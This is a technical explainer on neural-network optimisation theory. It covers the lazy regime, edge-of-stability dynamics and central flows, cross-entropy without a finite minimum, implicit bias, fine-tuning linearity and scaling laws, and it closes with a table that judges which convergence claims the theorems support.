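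The ball argument can begin at any step, so it might still apply after the early changes, when the residual is smaller. *The proton structure one mode at a time* (2026), which studies neural network fits to particle-scattering data, relies on a similar division of training. It predicts a short phase of rapid change, followed by a lazy phase in which the kernel can be treated as constant. But it also predicts that many of the kernel's eigenvalues will be zero, so full row rank would fail even in the lazy phase. A proof that started partway through training would also need a guarantee about the earlier phase, which the width theorems don't provide for ordinary networks.

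The term "lazy" can also be misleading. *Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2025) argues that in very wide networks the hidden layer as a whole changes even though each neuron barely does. In the wide two-weight model, for example, fitting the label moves the full weight vector by about 0.7 at any large width, while a typical neuron's movement shrinks like 1/√m. This is a reason not to assume that a network with a constant kernel learns nothing in its hidden layers. It does not imply that ordinary networks are lazy, and *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) notes that in practice they often operate far from the lazy limit.

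### Step sizes at the edge of stability

The sharpness of a loss is the largest eigenvalue of its Hessian. At an exact fit under squared loss, it equals the largest eigenvalue of the tangent kernel. Gradient descent with step size η is stable on a quadratic loss only if the sharpness is below 2/η, which is the same condition as η < 2/λmax in linear regression. Most proofs for nonlinear models use a step size small enough to meet this condition along the whole path, so that the loss falls at every step.

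In real training, the sharpness often doesn't stay below this limit. *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows* (Cohen, Damian and colleagues, 2024) shows a typical run of full-batch gradient descent on an image transformer, with squared loss and η = 0.01. The sharpness rose past the limit of 200 at around step 2,900. The weights then oscillated increasingly widely along the sharpest direction, and the loss went up. But the run did not diverge. The sharpness dropped below 200, the oscillations died down, and the cycle began again. For the rest of training, in a regime called the *edge of stability*, the sharpness hovered around 200 while the loss fluctuated from step to step but fell over longer periods.

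The oscillations themselves bring the sharpness down. Let w̄ be the centre of the oscillation, u the sharpest direction, S the sharpness and x the current displacement along u. Expanding the loss to third order gives

∇L(w̄ + xu) ≈ ∇L(w̄) + xSu + ½x²∇S(w̄)

Over many steps x averages to zero but x² averages to a positive value σ², so the average step contains the extra term −½ησ²∇S, which moves the weights towards lower sharpness S. In a quadratic approximation the Hessian is constant, so ∇S is zero and this term vanishes.

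Cohen and colleagues turn this into a *central flow*, a smooth path that follows the gradient plus this extra term, with σ² just large enough to keep the sharpness from exceeding 2/η. The loss falls steadily along this flow. The derivation is informal, but the flow accurately predicts the smoothed path of gradient descent on several architectures. Its predictions are less accurate for cross-entropy than for squared loss.

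Berthier (2026), in *The Multiple Timescales of Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability*, derives the central flow as a limit for a loss that consists of a steep valley plus a slight slope along its floor. The slope tends to zero while the step size η stays fixed. The more familiar limit, where η tends to zero, would not work because 2/η then grows without bound and the sharpness never reaches it. Berthier's derivation is formal rather than rigorous, and it relies on the limiting path staying stable, an assumption that fails in some artificial examples.

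The two-weight model shows the steering effect, though not the gradual rise in sharpness. From (2,0) with label 1, gradient flow ends at (2.06, 0.49), where the kernel u² + v² is 4.47. With η = 0.5, the stability limit 2/η is 4, so gradient descent cannot settle there.

| Step | (u, v) | Kernel | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (2, 0) | 4 | 0.5 |
| 1 | (2, 1) | 5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | (1.5, 0) | 2.25 | 0.5 |
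| 3 | (1.5, 0.75) | 2.81 | 0.008 |
| 4 | (1.45, 0.66) | 2.54 | 0.001 |
| limit | (1.46, 0.68) | 2.61 | 0 |

The large step costs two steps without progress and then leads to a different, flatter exact fit. A small-step theorem would predict neither.

The same oscillations help explain why kernels change. In one run of a four-layer network, Jiang and colleagues found that the kernel aligned with the labels mainly while sharpness was falling.

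| Steps | Sharpness | Average change in alignment per step |
|---|---|---|
| 72–75 | falling | +0.0029 |
| 75–96 | rising | +0.0003 |
| 96–102 | falling | +0.0048 |
| 102–117 | rising | −0.0014 |
| 117–120 | falling | +0.0065 |

### The edge of stability in language models

Large models train with mini-batches and adaptive optimisers, so comparing the sharpness with 2/η is not enough to tell whether they are at the edge of stability. Cai and colleagues instead simulate training on a quadratic approximation of the loss at a saved checkpoint, try a range of step sizes, and find the smallest one at which the weights diverge. If this critical step size is close to the one used in training, the model is at the edge of stability. They applied the test to more than 3,000 checkpoints from over 100 runs, with models of 43 million to 787 million parameters.

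Many of the checkpoints were at the edge, but not all. Training left the edge once the step size had decayed far enough, and with small batches it did not reach the edge for most of the run. In one set of runs, training at the edge was common with batches of 512 and 1,024 sequences but not with 256. A step size that was much too large took training past the edge. With a peak step size of 0.04, the step size in use was about ten times the critical one, and the final loss was higher.

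Cai and colleagues also found negative curvature throughout training. They had to add a term that cancelled it before they could run their test, because each gradient step on the quadratic approximation multiplies the displacement along a direction with curvature −λ by 1 + ηλ, so the displacement grows at any step size η. A linear model has no negative curvature under squared loss or cross-entropy, since both losses are convex in its weights. The measurements are therefore direct evidence that these language models differ from their linear approximations, although after the early phase the negative curvature was at most about a tenth as large as the strongest positive curvature.

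*A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics* (2026) found that a proxy for sharpness fell early in training and then rose through the rest of pretraining in OLMo-2 7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters. *Muon Sublates the Edge of Stability in LLM Pretraining* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studied Muon, a newer optimiser, in models of up to 1 billion parameters. A generalised sharpness still levelled off as in the classical account, but this no longer determined whether the loss was balanced or how successive updates lined up.

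None of this contradicts the small-step theorems. A suitable network trained with small enough steps converges as they guarantee, though it usually needs many more steps. Because training can leave the edge when the step size decays, a small-step analysis may also describe the end of some runs. But *Edge Flow* (2026), which proposes another continuous-time model, points out that the inequality that guarantees the loss falls at every step does not apply at the edge. The newer theories describe the path that gradient descent takes but do not prove that it ends at a global minimum.

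### Cross-entropy has no finite minimum on separable data

Most of the theorems in the earlier sections concern squared loss, while classifiers and language models usually train on cross-entropy. Take one example with feature 1 that belongs to the first of two classes. For a model with a single weight w, the cross-entropy is

L = log(1 + e^(−w))

The loss falls as w grows and never reaches zero. The same happens whenever a linear model can classify every training example correctly with some margin, because doubling the weights then lowers the loss further. The loss therefore has no minimiser for the weights to converge to.

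The loss also falls more slowly than with squared loss. Gradient flow on this example gives dw/dt = 1/(1 + e^w), so the weight grows roughly like log t and the loss falls roughly like 1/t. If the weight starts at zero, the loss is about 0.1 at time 10 and 0.001 at time 1,000. With squared loss and label 1, it would already be about 10⁻⁹ at time 10. A kernel that stays well conditioned doesn't restore the exponential rate. For small L the gradient's norm is about L, so |∇L|² shrinks like L², and no positive constant μ satisfies the PL* inequality |∇L|² ≥ μL as L approaches zero.

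This also invalidates the ball argument, which requires an exact fit at a finite distance from the starting point. A model trained on cross-entropy for long enough leaves every ball around that point. But real runs stop early, and Chizat and colleagues prove that for any fixed training time and any smooth loss, a large enough output scale keeps the model close to its linear approximation. A linear description of cross-entropy training can therefore be accurate for a run of limited length, but their theorem on exponential convergence doesn't apply because it requires a strongly convex loss.

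In language modelling, the two obstacles occur together. If one context has two different continuations, the loss for that context cannot reach zero. Minimising the loss would also require giving probability zero to every token that never follows the context, which no finite scores can do. Weight decay, which Cai and colleagues use in their runs, keeps the weights from growing forever by shrinking them at every step, but if a run settles, its final weights generally do not minimise the original loss.

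### Zero training loss does not determine test error

A theorem that guarantees zero loss for every list of labels also covers random labels. On CIFAR-10 with random labels, a network that fits the training set perfectly misclassifies about 90% of new images. The guarantee is the same for the true labels, so it cannot explain why a network trained on them is accurate on new data.

Full row rank leaves many exact fits when a model has more parameters than training examples. If the Jacobian of a single-output model has rank n at every exact fit, the exact fits form a surface of dimension p − n, as Li, Wang and Arora (2021) note in *What Happens after SGD Reaches Zero Loss?*. A network with a million parameters, one output and 50,000 training images would then have a 950,000-dimensional surface of exact fits. As in linear regression, the starting point and the method determine which exact fit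 training reaches.

The weights can also keep moving along the surface after they fit the data. Li and colleagues study SGD with label noise, which adds fresh noise to the labels at every step, so an exact fit no longer stops the updates. The weights jitter around the surface and drift along it, by a distance of order η² per step, towards points where the sum of the Hessian's eigenvalues is smaller. On the two-weight model's curve of exact fits, uv = 1, this sum is u² + v², so the weights drift towards (1,1) or (−1,−1).

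The number of examples needed to generalise can depend heavily on which exact fit training reaches. Li and colleagues consider a linear model with d weights, only a few of which are nonzero in the true solution, and write each weight as a difference of two squares. To generalise, gradient descent started in the lazy regime needs a number of examples proportional to d, while label-noise SGD needs a number proportional to log d times the number of nonzero weights. With ten nonzero weights out of a million, and ignoring constants, that is about 140 examples instead of a million.

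Lazy training does make test error easier to analyse, because the trained network is then a linear model whose features are known in advance. Jiang and colleagues cite a bound on the test error that is proportional to

√(yᵀK⁻¹y/n)

Full row rank makes K invertible here, but the size of the bound depends on the labels. In case A, with XXᵀ as the kernel, the squared length of the minimum-norm solution is yᵀK⁻¹y, which is 2 for the labels 1 and 2 and ⅔ for the labels 1 and 1. The rank condition does not constrain the labels, so a theorem about test error needs a further assumption about how they relate to the kernel.

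### Where a linear model is a reasonable description

Fine-tuning is the strongest case for the theory. A pretrained model often makes fairly good predictions on the new task before any further training, so |r(0)| is small, which lowers the laziness ratio because the two are proportional. Small classification tasks also give far fewer equations than the model has parameters. Fort and colleagues found that a linear approximation taken partway through training did as well as the full network, which also suggests that the theory suits fine-tuning, although the task in their experiments stayed the same.

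LoRA may be close to linear for the same reasons. One of its two thin matrices starts at zero, so the adapted model initially computes the same function as the pretrained one, like the two-weight model with v = 0. The product of the matrices is not linear in the parameters, but it is nearly linear while the matrix that starts at zero stays small and the other hardly changes.

Some fine-tuning runs are closer to linear than others. *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (2026) finds that the drift in a model's internal features during fine-tuning depends on the fine-tuning step size and the sharpness of the pretrained model. Reducing the step size late in pretraining makes the model sharper, and its features then drift much more during fine-tuning. This reduction is the usual way to finish pretraining, so standard practice may make fine-tuning less linear. Applying a convergence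 theorem to a particular fine-tuning run would require checking the kernel's smallest eigenvalue and how far the kernel moves.

Linear regression also reproduces *scaling laws*, the observation that a language model's loss falls roughly as a power of the amount of data and the number of parameters. Suppose direction j in weight space has eigenvalue 1/j² and contributes 1/j² to the starting error. SGD with a step size near 1 learns direction j after about j² steps, so after T steps it has learned about the first √T directions. The error left in the others is roughly

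1/(√T)² + 1/(√T + 1)² + … ≈ 1/√T

A hundred times as much data therefore cuts the error about tenfold. With only the first p features, the error levels off near 1/p, which gives a second power law, this one in the number of parameters. The exponents follow from the assumed eigenvalues and target, so the model shows how a power law can arise but does not predict its exponent for a real network.

These models usually assume a single pass over fresh examples, as Kim and colleagues do in their analysis of signSGD. Full row rank plays no part in this setting, where examples can far outnumber features and the goal is to predict new examples rather than fit old ones. For wide two-layer networks, Nitanda and Suzuki replace the positivity of the kernel matrix with the assumptions that the kernel's eigenvalues decay at a certain rate and that the target is simple enough relative to the kernel. Under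 these assumptions, averaged SGD reaches the best possible rate, which is faster than 1/√T.

### Which claims the theorems support

| Claim | Supported? | Basis or missing assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent with small enough steps minimises the squared loss of a linear model | yes | needs no rank condition |
| A smooth model with fewer than nk parameters cannot fit every list of labels | yes | equation count |
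| A wide enough two-layer ReLU network fits any labels on a fixed training set, with high probability from a random start | yes | squared loss, small steps and no parallel inputs; the sufficient widths are enormous |
| SGD with a fixed step size reaches zero squared loss on a linear model | with an assumption | the labels are consistent and the step is small enough |
| Gradient descent will take this particular network to zero squared loss | with an assumption | the Jacobian stays far enough from losing rank throughout a ball around the start, and the steps are small |
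| Fine-tuning on a small dataset behaves like linear regression | with an assumption | the tangent kernel hardly changes during the run |
| A network that fits its training data will predict new data well | with an assumption | the labels suit the kernel, or the method favours the right exact fit |
| Loss falls as a power of the amount of data | with an assumption | fresh examples, and eigenvalues and a target that follow power laws |
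| Pretraining a language model works because the model is over-parameterised | no | it has far fewer parameters than equations, and the minimum loss is positive |
| Training finds a global minimum because the Jacobian has full row rank almost everywhere | no | training can approach a point where the rank drops |
| Small-step convergence theorems cover training at the edge of stability | no | the loss need not fall at every step |
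| Cross-entropy training converges exponentially fast to a finite optimum on separable data | no | no finite optimum exists |
| Adam converges to an exact fit because gradient descent does | no | with a fixed step size and the usual settings, it may never settle |
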